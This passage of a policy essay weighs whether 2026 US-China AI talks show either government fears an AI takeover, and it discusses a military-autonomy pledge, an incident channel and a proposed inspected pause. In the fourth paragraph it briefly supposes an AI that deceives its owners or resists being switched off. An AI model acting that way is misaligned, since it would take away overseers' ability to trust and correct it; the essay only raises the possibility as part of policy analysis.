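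None of these outcomes limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was right to see no conflict between this and the military agreement, because a promise about who gives orders in a war doesn't slow research.

### Whether the talks contradict the denial

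The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is almost no evidence that a government holding one takes superintelligence seriously, because "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for all AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September says he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with it. The White House said China had agreed to the new name, but Beijing kept writing "AI" and said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

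The contents of the talks are more informative. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax eleven days before the summit ended, and he could have accepted everything his government agreed to without changing his mind. Keeping powerful models from terrorists reduces the risk that people misuse them. The incident channel might help with an AI that acts on its own, but officials could want it only to stop a hack from escalating into a war.

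Bessent's statement that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions" comes closest to an admission that people could lose control of AI. He was at least accepting that a machine might make a disastrous decision that no human wanted, which Vance's sabre could not do. But he could believe this because AI makes mistakes, without thinking that it might deceive its owners or resist being switched off.

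The talks therefore give no clear sign that the administration fears a takeover. China's willingness to hold them weakens the claim that it would never restrain itself, but Xi's words don't prove that it would, since a country that is behind has an obvious reason to urge caution on the one ahead. In September, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that Beijing still wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, an idea Trump dislikes.

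America could find out more by proposing a specific limit with inspections. It would risk little by asking, since it could keep developing AI at full speed while China considered the offer. If Beijing refused to admit inspectors on fair terms, people who think restraint is futile would have much better evidence than they do now. If Beijing agreed, the main objection to a pause would be much weaker. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
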